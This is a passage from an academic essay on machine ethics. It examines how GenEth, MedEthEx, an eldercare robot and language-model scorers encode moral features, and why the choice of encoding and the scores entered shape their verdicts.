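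| Patient | Advice with a finer autonomy scale | Advice with a duty to respect religious conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Long-standing religious belief | Accept | Accept |
| Irrational fear | Try again | Try again |
| Settled secular refusal | Accept | Try again |
| Religious belief and a misunderstanding | Try again | Accept |

Under the new duty, the secular man has the same vectors as the frightened one, so the worker should challenge his decision. The worker should also accept the believer's refusal without trying again to correct his mistake about his illness. The finer autonomy scale gives better advice on both patients, at least if religious belief matters here because it is part of a settled and informed choice. Someone who thinks religious conviction deserves special protection might disagree about the believer. The ethicist has to take a side to choose a repair, and the two original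 cases give no reason to prefer either.

Entering more cases could expose the fault. If an ethicist who had added the religious duty then entered the secular man's case and favoured accepting his refusal, GenEth would find a contradiction with the frightened man's case. If the ethicist entered the mistaken believer's case and favoured another conversation, that would contradict the first religious case. But once the ethicist has added the duty, the cases already entered are consistent, and nothing shows that either of these other two needs considering.

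Adding the duty "respect religious conviction" gives worse results than using a finer scale, but it is easier to notice. A reader who sees that duty on the list can ask why secular convictions have no such protection. With the finer scale, that question arises only if someone asks what makes a refusal score +2 instead of +1.

### What the program shows about disagreements

The Andersons also claim that GenEth can clarify disputes between ethicists. According to the 2014 paper, it reveals "precisely the nature of the disagreement", which may be over what features are present, their degrees or their relative weights. In the 2009 article, they made a similar prediction about such a framework and hoped it might even resolve some disputes.

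Suppose two ethicists separately enter the case of the recent convert who refuses an antibiotic into GenEth. One favours accepting his refusal, and the other favours trying again to change his mind. If one entered +2 for autonomy and the other +1, they seem to disagree about its degree in this case. If only one of them listed the stability of his beliefs as a feature, they seem to disagree about which features to include. If all their numbers match, they seem to disagree about how much autonomy matters compared with a life.

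The comparison helps by giving the ethicists something more specific to discuss than general principles. But it shows only how they entered their disagreement into the program, and the same disagreement could be entered in any of the three forms. An ethicist who thinks the convert should have more time to reflect could lower the convert's autonomy score, add a feature for stability, or leave the score at +2 and hold that the convert's life matters more. The program cannot determine which of these best describes the ethicist's reason.

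Identical vectors are especially hard to interpret when the verdicts differ. If one ethicist gives opposite verdicts on two cases with the same vector, the Andersons infer that a feature is missing or a feature's range is too narrow. If two ethicists assign the same vector to one case but give opposite verdicts, the Andersons add a third possible explanation, that the ethicists weigh the features differently. But the ethicists may instead disagree because of a consideration that neither of them listed.

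GenEth can also miss disagreements between ethicists. Two ethicists may both favour respecting a refusal, one because it is autonomous and the other because the treatment would do little good. If they enter only the agreed verdict and one set of numbers, nothing in the input shows that they would disagree about a more effective treatment.

### Faults that produce no contradiction

GenEth can find a contradiction only if someone has entered cases that conflict. In the driving example, the ethicist added two features, the speed limit and harm to persons, when entering the hospital case, but no contradiction required this. On the three features already listed, the hospital case has the same differentials as case 1, in which the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object. Both cases also have the same verdict, that the car should leave the driver in control. An ethicist who thought of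 no new features could have entered the hospital case without any warning.

The ethicist then widened the ranges for collision and harm in case 4, which involves the hay bale, although again no contradiction required it. With the old limits of -1 and +1, case 4 would have had the same differentials as case 6, in which a person is in front of the car, but the two cases would not have contradicted each other because the verdict in both is to take control. Anderson and Anderson record both additions as the ethicist's decisions. These additions show that a thoughtful ethicist can improve the encoding without being prompted, but not that the program would have detected the problems if a less thoughtful ethicist had missed them.

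In fact, the ethicist could have entered all six driving cases without ever listing harm to persons. Suppose the ethicist scores hitting the person in case 6 as a collision, with +1 for taking control and -1 for leaving the driver in control, and keeps the other published levels for the remaining four features. The differentials for the preferable actions are then:

| Case | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed limit |
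|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1. Clear lane | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2. Drifting | 0 | 2 | -2 | 0 |
| 3. Hospital | 0 | 0 | 2 | -2 |
| 4. Hay bale | 1 | 0 | -2 | 0 |
| 5. Excessive speed | 0 | 0 | -2 | 4 |
| 6. Person ahead | 2 | 0 | -2 | 0 |

Four clauses fit all six verdicts:

1. collision at least 1 (covers cases 4 and 6);
2. lane at least 1 (covers case 2);
3. speed limit at least 3 (covers case 5);
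4. collision at least 0, lane and autonomy each at least -1, and speed limit at least -3 (covers cases 1 and 3).

On this list, a person and a hay bale are the same kind of obstacle. The contradiction would appear if someone entered a case in which the car must hit one or the other and gave both collisions the same scores. Every differential would then be 0, so no rule could favour hitting the bale. Until someone entered such a case, the list would look complete even though it omits human injury.

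More cases won't expose an error that all the trainers share. Suppose every ethicist on a project underestimates the quality of life of a paralysed man who refuses treatment, so they all score the benefit of keeping him alive as small and favour accepting his refusal. If they treat other paralysed patients the same way, their levels and verdicts will never conflict, however many cases they enter. Leaving the features open removes the program designers' assumptions from the list, but the ethicists can still bring in their own with every case.

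Hooker and Kim object more broadly that professional ethicists' intuitions may be no more reliable than other people's. Their evidence is indirect, because the review they cite is about whether ethicists act on their moral beliefs, as they acknowledge in a footnote. But this problem can arise simply because the trainers are alike, even if they are no worse at judging than anyone else.

A contradiction can also disappear because someone adjusts a level to fit a verdict. Hooker and Kim quote the Andersons as writing in 2011 that they used ethicists' intuitions to determine both the levels and the preferable actions. An ethicist who is sure that a worker should respect a certain refusal may therefore conclude that the refusal was fully autonomous and enter +2. The case then supports the rule that workers should respect fully autonomous refusals, but it barely tests that rule, because the ethicist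 chose the level to fit the verdict.

Changing a level after a contradiction is sometimes right. The ethicist may have overlooked that the patient fully understood his illness, and correcting the level then improves the encoding. But the program receives the same number whether the ethicist has noticed a fact about the patient or only wants to keep a verdict.

### Agreement on verdicts

The Andersons tested GenEth's principles by comparing the system's answers with those of ethicists, which they call an Ethical Turing Test after Alan Turing's proposal to judge machine intelligence by behaviour. They gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of their 140 answers, or 88%, and on each question a majority agreed with it.

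About 60% of the questions came from cases used in training. One of the five participants was the project ethicist, who agreed with the system every time. The other four ethicists agreed with it in 95 of 112 answers, or 85%, which is still a good result and some evidence that the verdicts weren't peculiar to one person.

However, the test provides little evidence about the encoding, because the ethicists judged the actions and not the features or levels. One new question described a driver who is "mildly exceeding the speed limit". Under the published driving principle, the answer depends on how someone scores those words. If leaving the driver in control scores -1 on the speed limit and taking control scores +1, the car should take control. If the scorer considers the excess too small to count and enters 0 for both, the car should leave the driver alone. If the two scores differ by only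 1, the principle favours both actions. An ethicist's agreement with the system's answer therefore shows only that the chosen numbers led to an acceptable verdict. The numbers may still describe the case badly, and the ethicist might have chosen different ones.

The same is true of larger mistakes. Six of the eight driving questions were the training cases. The driving principle would agree with an ethicist on all six even if it left out harm to persons, so a perfect score on them wouldn't show that anything was missing.

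Disagreement would be more informative than agreement, since an ethicist who rejects an answer may have noticed something missing from the numbers. Anderson and Anderson instead suggest improving the result by "simply rewording test questions to more pointedly reflect the ethical features involved". This is reasonable if a question was ambiguous. If an ethicist imagines a driver speeding on an empty motorway and a scorer imagines one speeding on a school street, they are judging different cases, and their disagreement is not evidence about the learned principle.

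But a question that emphasises the system's features also encourages the ethicists to judge the case by those features alone. For example, an ethicist might object to taking control because a sudden intervention could startle the driver. If the developers reword the question to mention only the speed limit and the driver's autonomy, the ethicist may drop the objection, which would raise agreement without improving the encoding. The reworded question is a fairer test of the thresholds GenEth learned, because everyone starts from the same description, but it makes a missing feature harder to find.

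## Who or what scores a new case

During training, the project ethicist assigns each case a level for each moral feature. But the ethicist isn't there when a nurse consults MedEthEx about a new patient, or when a robot finds that a patient won't take her pills, and the learned principle can't be applied until someone or something supplies the levels. Designers have used a questionnaire, a second learned model and, more recently, language models to do this.

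### A questionnaire for health-care workers

MedEthEx asks its users about the patient and works out the levels from their answers, so they don't need to know what a +2 means. The Andersons and Armen laid out the questions for each duty as a finite-state machine, a diagram in which each answer determines the next step. Most paths end at a level, but if a user can't answer a question, the program asks them to find out more.

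In one case, a man refuses a life-saving antibiotic. The questions about autonomy follow the three criteria for a fully autonomous decision. The worker answers that the man understands what will happen without the drug and is under no outside pressure, but is refusing because of an irrational fear of medication. These answers give autonomy scores of +1 for accepting the refusal and -1 for trying again. Because the man will probably die without the drug, trying again scores much better on both harm and benefit, so MedEthEx advises another attempt.

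The questionnaire makes the scorer's job easier. A nurse can probably judge whether a patient understands his illness more reliably than she can choose between +1 and +2 for respect for autonomy. If she doesn't know whether he understands, she doesn't have to guess. If two nurses reach different levels, they can find the question they answered differently.

Some of the questions still require moral judgment. Suppose the man is afraid of the antibiotic because his brother died of an allergic reaction to one. His fear has a basis, although doctors could test him for the allergy. If the worker calls it irrational, MedEthEx advises her to talk to him again. If she doesn't, and he meets the other criteria, it advises her to accept his refusal, which will probably kill him.

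The levels also leave out much of what the worker has entered. Three yes-or-no criteria allow eight combinations of answers, and seven lead to +1. A patient who misunderstands his diagnosis, one whose family is pressing him to refuse and one who is in too much pain to think all get the same level and, if their lives are at risk, the same advice to try again. But the first needs a better explanation, the second a private conversation and the third pain relief.

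### A decision tree for the eldercare robot

The eldercare robot has to score its options over and over, with nobody to answer questions. It starts from ten perceptions, each either true or false, which it gets from its initial settings and its sensors:

- the battery is low;
- the battery is fully charged;
- it is time for a medication reminder;
- the robot has reminded the patient;
- the patient has refused medication;
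- there has been no interaction;
- the patient has been immobile for a long time;
- the robot has tried to engage her;
- the robot has warned her;
- she has ignored a warning.

Liao and colleagues describe how a decision tree, a model that reaches its output through a series of questions about the input, turns these perceptions into levels for the robot's six actions on its seven duties. A learning program built the tree from examples in which the project ethicist supplied the levels for particular situations. Anderson and Anderson explain in *Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* that the robot then uses the learned principle to sort its actions and carries out the highest-ranked one.

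The tree has to supply far more numbers than the principle, which has 70 (ten clauses with seven minimums each). Ten perceptions allow 1,024 combinations, or 768 without those in which the battery is both low and fully charged. Each combination needs 42 levels, for a total of more than 32,000, although many of the combinations will never occur. Where the ethicist gave no example, the tree extrapolates from the others, and its output doesn't show which levels were extrapolated and which the ethicist chose.

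Liao and colleagues work through a situation in which it is time for the patient's medication, the robot has reminded her, she has refused, and the battery is fully charged. The other six perceptions are false. The tree gives these levels, on which positive numbers are always good:

| Duty | **Warn** | Notify | Seek task | Charge | Engage | Remind |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Commitments | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | -1 |
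| Readiness | 0 | 0 | -1 | 1 | -1 | -1 |
| Harm | 1 | 1 | -1 | -1 | -1 | -1 |
| Good | -1 | -1 | 1 | -1 | -1 | -1 |
| Non-interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Autonomy | -1 | -2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Immobility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The verdict is "warn", which means telling the patient that the robot will notify an overseer if she keeps refusing. Warning and notifying have the same levels on every duty except autonomy, where warning is one step better. That satisfies clause 5 of the principle, which favours an action that is at most one step worse than the alternative on readiness and no worse on any other duty. No clause favours notifying over warning. The other four actions rank lower because each does worse on harm.

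This verdict is sensible because it gives the patient a chance to change her mind before anyone else gets involved. But some of the levels behind it are puzzling. Going back to look for a task scores 1 on good to the patient, although she still hasn't had her medicine, while warning her scores -1. Perhaps the ethicist thought she would be happier if the robot left her alone, but the table doesn't show whether that was the reason.

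### One step on one duty

In the table, warning the patient and notifying the overseer both score 1 on minimising harm, which implies that they prevent the same amount of harm. This may be right for most patients. But if the medicine controls the patient's heart rhythm and she has ignored warnings before, a scorer could reasonably decide that a warning prevents some harm (1) and notifying the overseer prevents much harm (2).

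Changing only that number gives these differentials:

| | Commitments | Readiness | Harm | Good | Non-interaction | Autonomy | Immobility |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Notify minus warn, as published | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | -1 | 0 |
| Notify minus warn, with notify at 2 on harm | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | -1 | 0 |
| Minimums in clause 7 | -1 | – | 1 | -2 | – | – | 0 |

The new differentials satisfy clauses 7 and 10, so notifying is preferable to warning. The reverse doesn't hold, because warning is now one step worse on harm. Only clauses 1 and 2 allow that, and both require the preferred action to do better at preventing immobility, which warning doesn't. Notifying is also preferable to the other four actions. The robot would therefore report the patient without warning her first, although the principle hasn't changed.

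Harm isn't the only duty on which a single step matters. Raising "notify" by one step on each of the seven duties in turn gives these results:

| Duty on which "notify" gains one step | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Harm, commitments or non-interaction | Notify |
| Autonomy or immobility | Draw between warn and notify |
| Readiness or good | Warn |

Some of these changes are easy to defend. For example, a call to the overseer may bring a visitor, so a scorer could well give it a 1 on minimising non-interaction.

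A verdict should change when more harm is at stake, so this sensitivity isn't a fault in itself. Clause 7 sets no condition on autonomy, so one extra step of prevented harm can outweigh any loss of autonomy. Many ethicists would accept that for a heart drug. But none of the ten perceptions identifies the drug, so if the patient refuses a vitamin pill in otherwise identical circumstances, the tree receives the same input and returns the same 42 levels. To make the robot treat the two refusals differently, someone would have to add a perception and new examples rather than change the principle.

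Liao and colleagues, who include both Andersons, acknowledge that much of this knowledge is implicit, including the link between perceptions and actions, the levels themselves, the clauses that decide a comparison and the cases behind those clauses. They write that the robot's software at the time therefore could not explain why it took an action, and they propose a way of building explanations from arguments. In the same year, Anderson and colleagues wrote that learned principles can serve as a basis for justifying a robot's behaviour. The two claims are compatible, since a system can contain the material for an explanation without being able to produce one. The principle could supply a reason for this verdict, which is that warning respects the patient's autonomy more and does as well on everything else. But her daughter might want to know why a warning counts as preventing as much harm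 as a call, and that answer is in the tree and the ethicist's examples.

### Where time and probability go

Anderson and Anderson keep their "meta-features", time and probability, out of the learned principle, so the scorer has to account for them. This division is reasonable because a principle about harm and autonomy shouldn't have to specify how quickly each drug wears off.

The robot's scorer has little room for time or probability. Time enters mainly through thresholds. Someone has to decide how long a patient must stay still before "persistent immobility" becomes true, and the robot treats a patient who has been still for one minute less as being in a different situation. Each perception is either true or false, even if the sensor is only 60% reliable in detecting a refusal, so the tree cannot account for the doubt.

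According to Liao and colleagues, the existing version also treated every perception as a fact. If the battery sensor reported both a low and a full battery, the software couldn't detect the conflict. They propose adding rules to detect such contradictions. These rules would help with a faulty sensor, but they wouldn't catch perceptions that are wrong yet consistent with each other.

### Language models that name the values

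A language model can read a case written in ordinary words, including the name of the drug, and doesn't need a fixed list of duties. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) built an early system of this kind, Kaleido, to show how different values bear on the same decision. They had GPT-4 name the values, rights and duties relevant to 31,000 everyday situations and label each as supporting the action, opposing it or depending on context. They then trained a smaller model on the resulting 218,000 entries.

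For a new situation, the full system generates 100 candidate values, rights and duties and removes those that seem irrelevant or repetitive. Each remaining one gets a relevance score and a valence, which is positive if it supports the action and negative if it opposes it. Sorensen and colleagues didn't intend Kaleido mainly as a judge, but they show how to get a verdict from it:

verdict on an action = sum of (relevance × valence) over all the values, rights and duties named.

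A user can inspect every term in this sum and give a weight of zero to any value that shouldn't count.

The system is good at naming values. Three human reviewers unanimously approved 91% of GPT-4's entries, and when asked what was missing, they suggested something only 0.35% of the time. In a separate comparison, people preferred lists from the largest version of Kaleido to GPT-4's 58% of the time. Kaleido also responds to context. If Leticia kisses Marco, consent could count for or against the kiss, but if Marco doesn't agree, consent counts against it. A system like this makes it less likely that a list will omit a whole consideration, as the driving list could have omitted harm to persons.

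Its verdicts are less impressive. Sorensen and colleagues tested them on four collections of moral judgments without training the system on any of them:

| Collection | Kaleido | Always giving the most common answer | Delphi |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ETHICS | 77.9% | 51.6% | 86.2% |
| Moral Stories | 75.4% | 50.0% | 86.5% |
| SBIC | 64.4% | 63.1% | 82.9% |
| Social Chemistry | 48.2% | 46.7% | 78.0% |

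Delphi had an advantage because it was trained on this kind of data. Fitting a simple correction to Kaleido's outputs raised its result on Social Chemistry to 63.0%, so some of the errors came from how the sum was converted into a verdict, not from the values.

A more basic problem is that the sum weights each value by its relevance score, and relevance isn't the same as importance. In training, the relevant examples were values that GPT-4 had named for a situation, and the irrelevant ones came from other situations. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the score is therefore closer to the chance that GPT-4 would have named a value. Its correlation with the share of people who consider the value relevant is only 0.25 to 0.31. If breaking a lunch appointment would save a life, both the promise and the life are clearly relevant, so the sum could count them about equally. MedEthEx's levels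 are crude, but they distinguish some harm from severe harm.

The sum can also count the same concern several times. For "driving at the maximum speed of the road", Kaleido lists efficiency in favour and six items against, each of which adds its own term. Three of the six are about obeying the law (rule-following, law-abiding behaviour and the duty to follow traffic laws), and the other three are about safety. Counting the law against this action is also odd, because most readers would take the maximum speed to mean the legal limit.

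When the values in a case conflict, Kaleido's verdict becomes less certain, and Sorensen and colleagues found that this uncertainty helps predict which situations people regard as ambiguous or controversial. A system could use it to hand difficult cases to a person, which could be useful to the Andersons, who think machines should not decide where ethicists disagree.

### Adding logic to a language model

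Several later systems combine a language model with a logical check. *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement* (2024) presents Logic-Explainer, in which a language model suggests the moral violation in an action and writes an explanation. A logic program works backwards from the conclusion to check whether the stated facts support it, and the system refines the explanation over several rounds. This raised the share of logically valid explanations from 22.9% to 65.1% on an easy set of cases and from 10.3% to 55.2% on a hard one.

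*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) uses a similar combination to produce dilemmas for training other models. A language model takes situations from four classical works and writes each situation and two competing duties as logical constraints. A solver, which tests whether constraints can all be true together, then checks that the agent could fulfil either duty but not both. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed.

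These checks catch faulty reasoning from a description, but they can miss errors in the description itself. If a language model wrongly writes that the man who fears medication has made a fully autonomous choice, a valid argument then leads to accepting his refusal. Similarly, a character in a novel who could help a friend now and keep a promise a day late faces no real dilemma. The solver will still approve the dilemma if the language model leaves the possibility of delay out of the constraints.

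The rule applied after scoring can be very simple. In *Formal Raising* (2026), each action gets a 1 for every ethical property it violates and a 0 for every one it doesn't. The properties are ranked by priority, and the system prefers the action with fewer violations at the highest priority where their counts differ. Lying to save a life needs no special exception, because protecting life has a higher priority than truthfulness. Anyone can follow this rule, but only after someone or something has decided whether, say, an evasive answer violates truthfulness. The scores also don't measure how serious a violation is, so two trivial violations count for more than one terrible one at the same priority.

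Language models can also assign levels on a scale. *MedConstBench* (2026) uses a panel of models to rate answers to medical ethics questions on twelve criteria, such as whether the answer considers a just distribution of resources. Each judge gives a 0, 1 or 2, and the benchmark averages the ratings. No model judges its own answers. The panel rates answers, not actions, but a similar panel could score cases for MedEthEx and would reduce the influence of any one model's quirks. However, an average of 1 can mean that every judge gave a 1 or that half gave a 0 and half gave a 2, and such a split would be a reason to ask a person.

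A panel also can't correct a tendency that its members share. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) reports that all 11 models tested favoured justice over the other biomedical principles and mostly understood it as equal distribution, less often as giving more to those in greater need. The study recorded choices rather than levels, but a panel of such models might well score equal shares as the just option even where an ethicist would give a larger share to a patient with a rare and expensive disease. The models differed a good deal on other principles. They favoured nonmaleficence at rates ranging from 31% to 58%, so replacing one model with another could change the levels while the learned principle stayed the same.

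Such scores are hard to check against people's, because people disagree with each other about them. A model that often disagreed with one physician might still score cases as well as another physician does.

### Whether models notice what matters

A model has to detect a harm before it can score it. Most tests of moral reasoning don't measure this, because their cases are short and mention little besides the morally important facts. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, reviews 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. Only one gave models a raw stream of information from which to pick out the relevant details. About a third tested in some form whether models attend to the right features, which *Beyond Verdicts* calls moral sensitivity. Only three tested whether a model can identify when it needs more information, the situation that MedEthEx's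 request to find out more is meant to handle.

Snoswell and colleagues think that giving models neatly prepared cases does 99% of the work for them. The percentage is rhetorical, but the concern applies to scoring. A nurse's notes on a patient may run to many pages, and the remark that his son answers every question for him may appear only once. A scorer that misses it will overrate the patient's autonomy.

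In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested how much difference the preparation makes. They gave six language models from 2024 and early 2025 twelve published moral vignettes and asked them to list the morally relevant features, weight them, give reasons, reach a judgment and name any further information that would help. Lay people answered the same questions, and 590 other people compared the answers in pairs. Four of the six models did significantly better than the lay people at identifying relevant features, and none did worse.

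For a second experiment, the researchers wrote twelve new vignettes that used less morally loaded language and mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details. This time three of the six models were significantly worse than lay people at identifying the features, and the other three did about as well. Two of the three weaker models were also significantly worse at weighting the features. But once models had listed some features, they did about as well as lay people at giving reasons and reaching conclusions. Professional philosophers did no better than lay people on any measure.

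The differences were moderate. The best model's lead in the first experiment corresponds to winning about 58% of its comparisons with the lay answers, and the worst model's deficit in the second corresponds to winning about 41%. The human standard was fairly high because the researchers used the best of several lay answers to each vignette. The experiments also used different stories, so the extra details may not explain the whole change. Even so, a system's success on tidy cases is poor evidence that it could score untidy ones.

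*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results. Eight newer models listed the relevant features of 1,000 short cases, with and without distractions. The distractions were emotional or neutral stories placed before the case, irrelevant details within it, and unrelated chat histories. A separate program measured how similar in meaning each model's two lists were. Average similarity ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, where 1 is the maximum, compared with 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the model, for lists from unrelated cases. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but the content stayed much the same.

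Kilov and colleagues point out that stability is necessary for moral sensitivity but doesn't prove it, since a model that gave the same generic list every time would be perfectly stable. They rely on earlier work for the claim that models do well on the undistracted cases. Their cases are still short texts about a moral problem, so the study doesn't show whether a model would notice such a problem in a long record of ordinary events.

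The changing number of features could affect the score even if their content is stable. In a sum like Kaleido's, safety gets more weight when the model splits it into three items than when it lists it once. A fixed list of duties avoids this because every safety concern is counted in the same number.

An average can also stay high when one important feature is lost. Suppose a model lists ten features of a case, and after a distraction nine still have matches at 0.85, but the closest match for the tenth is 0.6, about the level for unrelated cases. The average is 0.825, within the range the eight models achieved. If the tenth feature is the son who answers for his father, the scorer has lost the fact that should have lowered the father's autonomy from +2 to +1.

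## Whether the moral judgment and the opacity have only moved

Whoever or whatever assigns the levels, the learned principle applies only to the finished numbers. This suggests an objection that would stand even if every score were sensible:

1. The verdict depends on the encoding.
2. The encoding requires moral judgments that reasonable people can dispute.
3. The learned principle neither states those judgments nor justifies them.
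4. Therefore an explicit principle does not make the grounds of the verdict explicit.

The conclusion is too strong, because MedEthEx's clauses do state some of the grounds, for instance that any harm justifies another attempt to persuade a patient whose refusal isn't fully autonomous. It follows only that other grounds stay outside the principle. How much this matters depends on how often those grounds decide the case.

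In MedEthEx they decide it often, but mostly through one score. Among the 18 possible cases, 33 pairs differ by a single grade on a single duty, and the advice differs in 10 of these pairs:

| Duty on which the two cases differ | Pairs | Pairs with different advice |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nonmaleficence | 12 | 2 |
| Beneficence | 12 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 9 | 7 |

A worker who can't decide whether a harm is moderate or severe can enter either, because the advice will be the same. But if they are unsure whether a refusal is fully autonomous, the answer they choose usually determines the advice.

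The second premise also fits some scores better than others. Few people would dispute that death from an untreated infection is a severe harm, but the autonomy score, which matters most, is the most open to dispute.

Anderson and Anderson can answer the third premise by pointing out that the principle comes with its cases. GenEth keeps a database that links each training case to its features, its duties and the clause it satisfies, so a system could defend a choice by citing the cases behind it and their origin. These citations do justify the thresholds. If someone asks why a lead of 3 on autonomy is enough to accept a refusal, the system can cite the case of the religious patient who refused the antibiotic. But the citation doesn't explain why accepting his refusal scored +2, because the case was entered with its scores already assigned.

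### Three different complaints

Critics can mean three things when they say that the moral judgment has only moved.

| Complaint | Support from the premises | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Someone made a moral judgment outside the learned rule | Premise 2, while premise 1 makes it important | Nothing |
| Nobody can see that judgment | Premise 3, in part | No other record shows it |
| Nobody can challenge that judgment | None directly | The people affected have no way to dispute it |

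The Andersons would accept that someone made a moral judgment. In the 2021 interview with Anderson and colleagues, Michael Anderson says that ethics has experts, like any academic discipline, and that people will have to do the hard work of deciding how machines should behave towards them. The fact that ethicists did moral work is therefore a reason not to describe the result as something a machine found out about morality, but it is no objection to GenEth itself.

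People can see the moral judgment only if the designers keep a record of it. A hospital could store a worker's answers to MedEthEx's questions with the levels. The eldercare robot's levels come from a decision tree with no reasons attached, so for that robot the complaint that the judgment and the opacity have only moved is largely right.

Being able to see a judgment is also different from being able to challenge it. A jury usually gives no reasons, yet a defendant can appeal against its verdict. A patient might see that his refusal scored +1 and understand the score, but have nobody to complain to. GenEth lets its users add, edit and delete cases, so the ethicists who made the encoding can challenge it at any time. It gives no such role to the patients and drivers whose cases it describes.

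### Anscombe and the problem of relevant descriptions

The objection has an older philosophical counterpart. In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), Elizabeth Anscombe briefly criticises Kant and John Stuart Mill for overlooking how much depends on the way someone describes an action.

Kant's test is whether the maxim of an action, the principle on which a person acts, could be a law for everyone. A lie to a murderer at the door can be described as "telling a lie" or "telling a lie to save a friend's life", and the two descriptions give different maxims. Anscombe calls the test useless without stipulations about which descriptions count as relevant. Mill held that people should follow a principle of utility when an action falls under only one, and calculate consequences only when it falls under none or several. Anscombe replies that almost any action that falls under one principle can be described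 so that it falls under several.

Like Kant's rule, GenEth's needs a stipulation of which descriptions are relevant to a dilemma. Anscombe found this missing in Kant, but GenEth provides it in a list of duties that anyone can read, so the Andersons have a good reply to this part of the criticism. The list may be poor, as the driving list arguably is, but a reader can say what is wrong with it.

A second point in the same paper is harder to answer. Suppose a customer orders potatoes from a grocer, who delivers them and sends a bill. In normal circumstances these facts justify saying that the customer owes the grocer money. But they don't entail it, because exceptional circumstances can always make a difference. No one can list all the exceptions beforehand, since one can always imagine another.

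The step from facts to "fully autonomous" works the same way. Suppose a patient explains his diagnosis correctly, shows no sign of fear and says that nobody is pressuring him. These facts normally justify a +2, but not if his son threatened him the day before. MedEthEx's designers could add a question about threats, but the next patient might have had an interpreter who softened the prognosis. A questionnaire can catch more of these exceptions, but the score will never follow logically from the answers.

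This doesn't make the score arbitrary. Anscombe accepts that the ordinary facts are a justification in normal circumstances, so a worker who can cite them has a reason for the +2. A critic can then try to defeat that reason with a further fact. But a reviewer who sees only the number doesn't have any of these facts.

In the interview, Susan Leigh Anderson gives the example of a vaccination record that might show only that minority communities took up fewer of the doses they were offered. It would leave out their legitimate past reasons for distrust, and whether the offers reached people without internet access. She thinks ethicists are more likely than others to insist on including such details. This is a good argument for involving them, and in making it she concedes that a description can distort a moral question before anyone applies a principle to it.

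### O'Neill and Herman on what comes before the rule

Two philosophers sympathetic to Kant have tried to explain the step that Anscombe thought was missing. In *The Practice of Moral Judgment* (1993), Barbara Herman argues that people learn rules of moral salience as they grow up. These rules train a person to notice that a situation involves, say, someone's pain or a promise, and so to describe the action in terms that Kant's test can assess. They don't determine whether the action is right. In *Modern Moral Philosophy and the Problem of Relevant Descriptions* (2004), Onora O'Neill quotes Herman as writing that the rules "provide the descriptive moral categories" for forming maxims.

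A GenEth list looks much like a written set of such rules for one job. This favours the Andersons, because others can inspect the list, unlike the rules a person absorbs from their upbringing. However, the list gives only headings, such as "autonomy" in MedEthEx. A person with the training Herman describes notices that a patient glances at his son before every answer, but MedEthEx relies on the worker to notice this.

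O'Neill doubts that finding the right description is the main task. A spectator can ask how best to describe something that has already happened, but a person deciding what to do has no finished act to describe and is looking for an action that would satisfy several principles at once. In Kant's terms, a determining judgment brings a given case under a known rule, and a reflecting judgment looks for a rule to fit a given case. According to *Reflections of Reason*, O'Neill thinks practical judgment is neither. *Reflections of Reason* itself treats practical judgment as determining, but with a significant role for reflection.

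On O'Neill's view, judgment also has to supply the options. In MedEthEx, the worker can only accept a refusal or try again. A thoughtful doctor might stop mentioning surgery to the man with the facial growth and ask whether he would talk to someone about his low mood. That could respect his refusal and still do him good, but changing the levels for autonomy or benefit can't add it to the options being compared. A learned principle can only be used to rank the options it is given. The eldercare robot has an intermediate option, warning the patient before notifying anyone, because its designers thought of it.

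O'Neill (2018) concludes that no algorithm will resolve moral and political issues, because people need practical judgment to put principles into effect. The Andersons want only a rule for choosing among a robot's six actions or a car's two, and someone can use judgment beforehand to make those options good.

### Words that already evaluate

The names of the duties also raise a problem, because "harm" and "autonomy" aren't neutral labels for facts. John McDowell's *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981) criticises the idea that a word for a virtue or vice combines a plain description with a separate expression of approval or disapproval. If it did, someone who didn't share the attitude could learn the description alone and apply the word correctly to new cases. McDowell doubts that this is always possible. Kind actions, for example, may have nothing in common that a person could recognise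 without some sense of why kindness matters.

The same is true of many judgments about harm and benefit. Suppose a deaf man refuses an operation that would probably let him hear speech, partly because of a false rumour about its risks, so his refusal is less than fully autonomous. Two scorers may agree completely on how well he would hear and still score the benefit differently. If a scorer regards deafness as a serious impairment, she enters a large benefit, and MedEthEx advises trying again to persuade him. If she regards life in a signing community as no worse than a hearing life, she enters no benefit, and MedEthEx advises accepting his refusal.

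People who share a practice can apply evaluative words very consistently, so such scores are not merely subjective. Any two surgeons, for example, would call a needless amputation a harm. McDowell's argument also gives the Andersons a reason to prefer trained ethicists and clinicians to a checklist of physical facts. But if he is right, a reader who doesn't share the scorers' outlook can't fully reconstruct their scores from the facts of the case. Publishing a longer factual definition would help with some levels but not others.

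Some people reject McDowell's argument and think that description and evaluation can be separated. They could try to define each level in factual terms, but they would have to do so for every duty. MedEthEx's definitions leave most of that work to the scorer, because they use phrases such as "sufficient understanding" and "severe harm".

### Graff on moral sensitivity

Graff (2024) makes the most direct recent criticism in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*. Graff draws on McDowell, Martha Nussbaum and others influenced by Aristotle, who hold that nobody can reliably do the right thing without moral sensitivity, the skill of recognising which features of a situation matter morally, and how. On this view, no finite set of rules captures the skill, people acquire it through practice and guidance, and it works rather like perception. In Nussbaum's example, a good friend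 responds partly to a shared history, which no general rule about friends can include because it happened only once.

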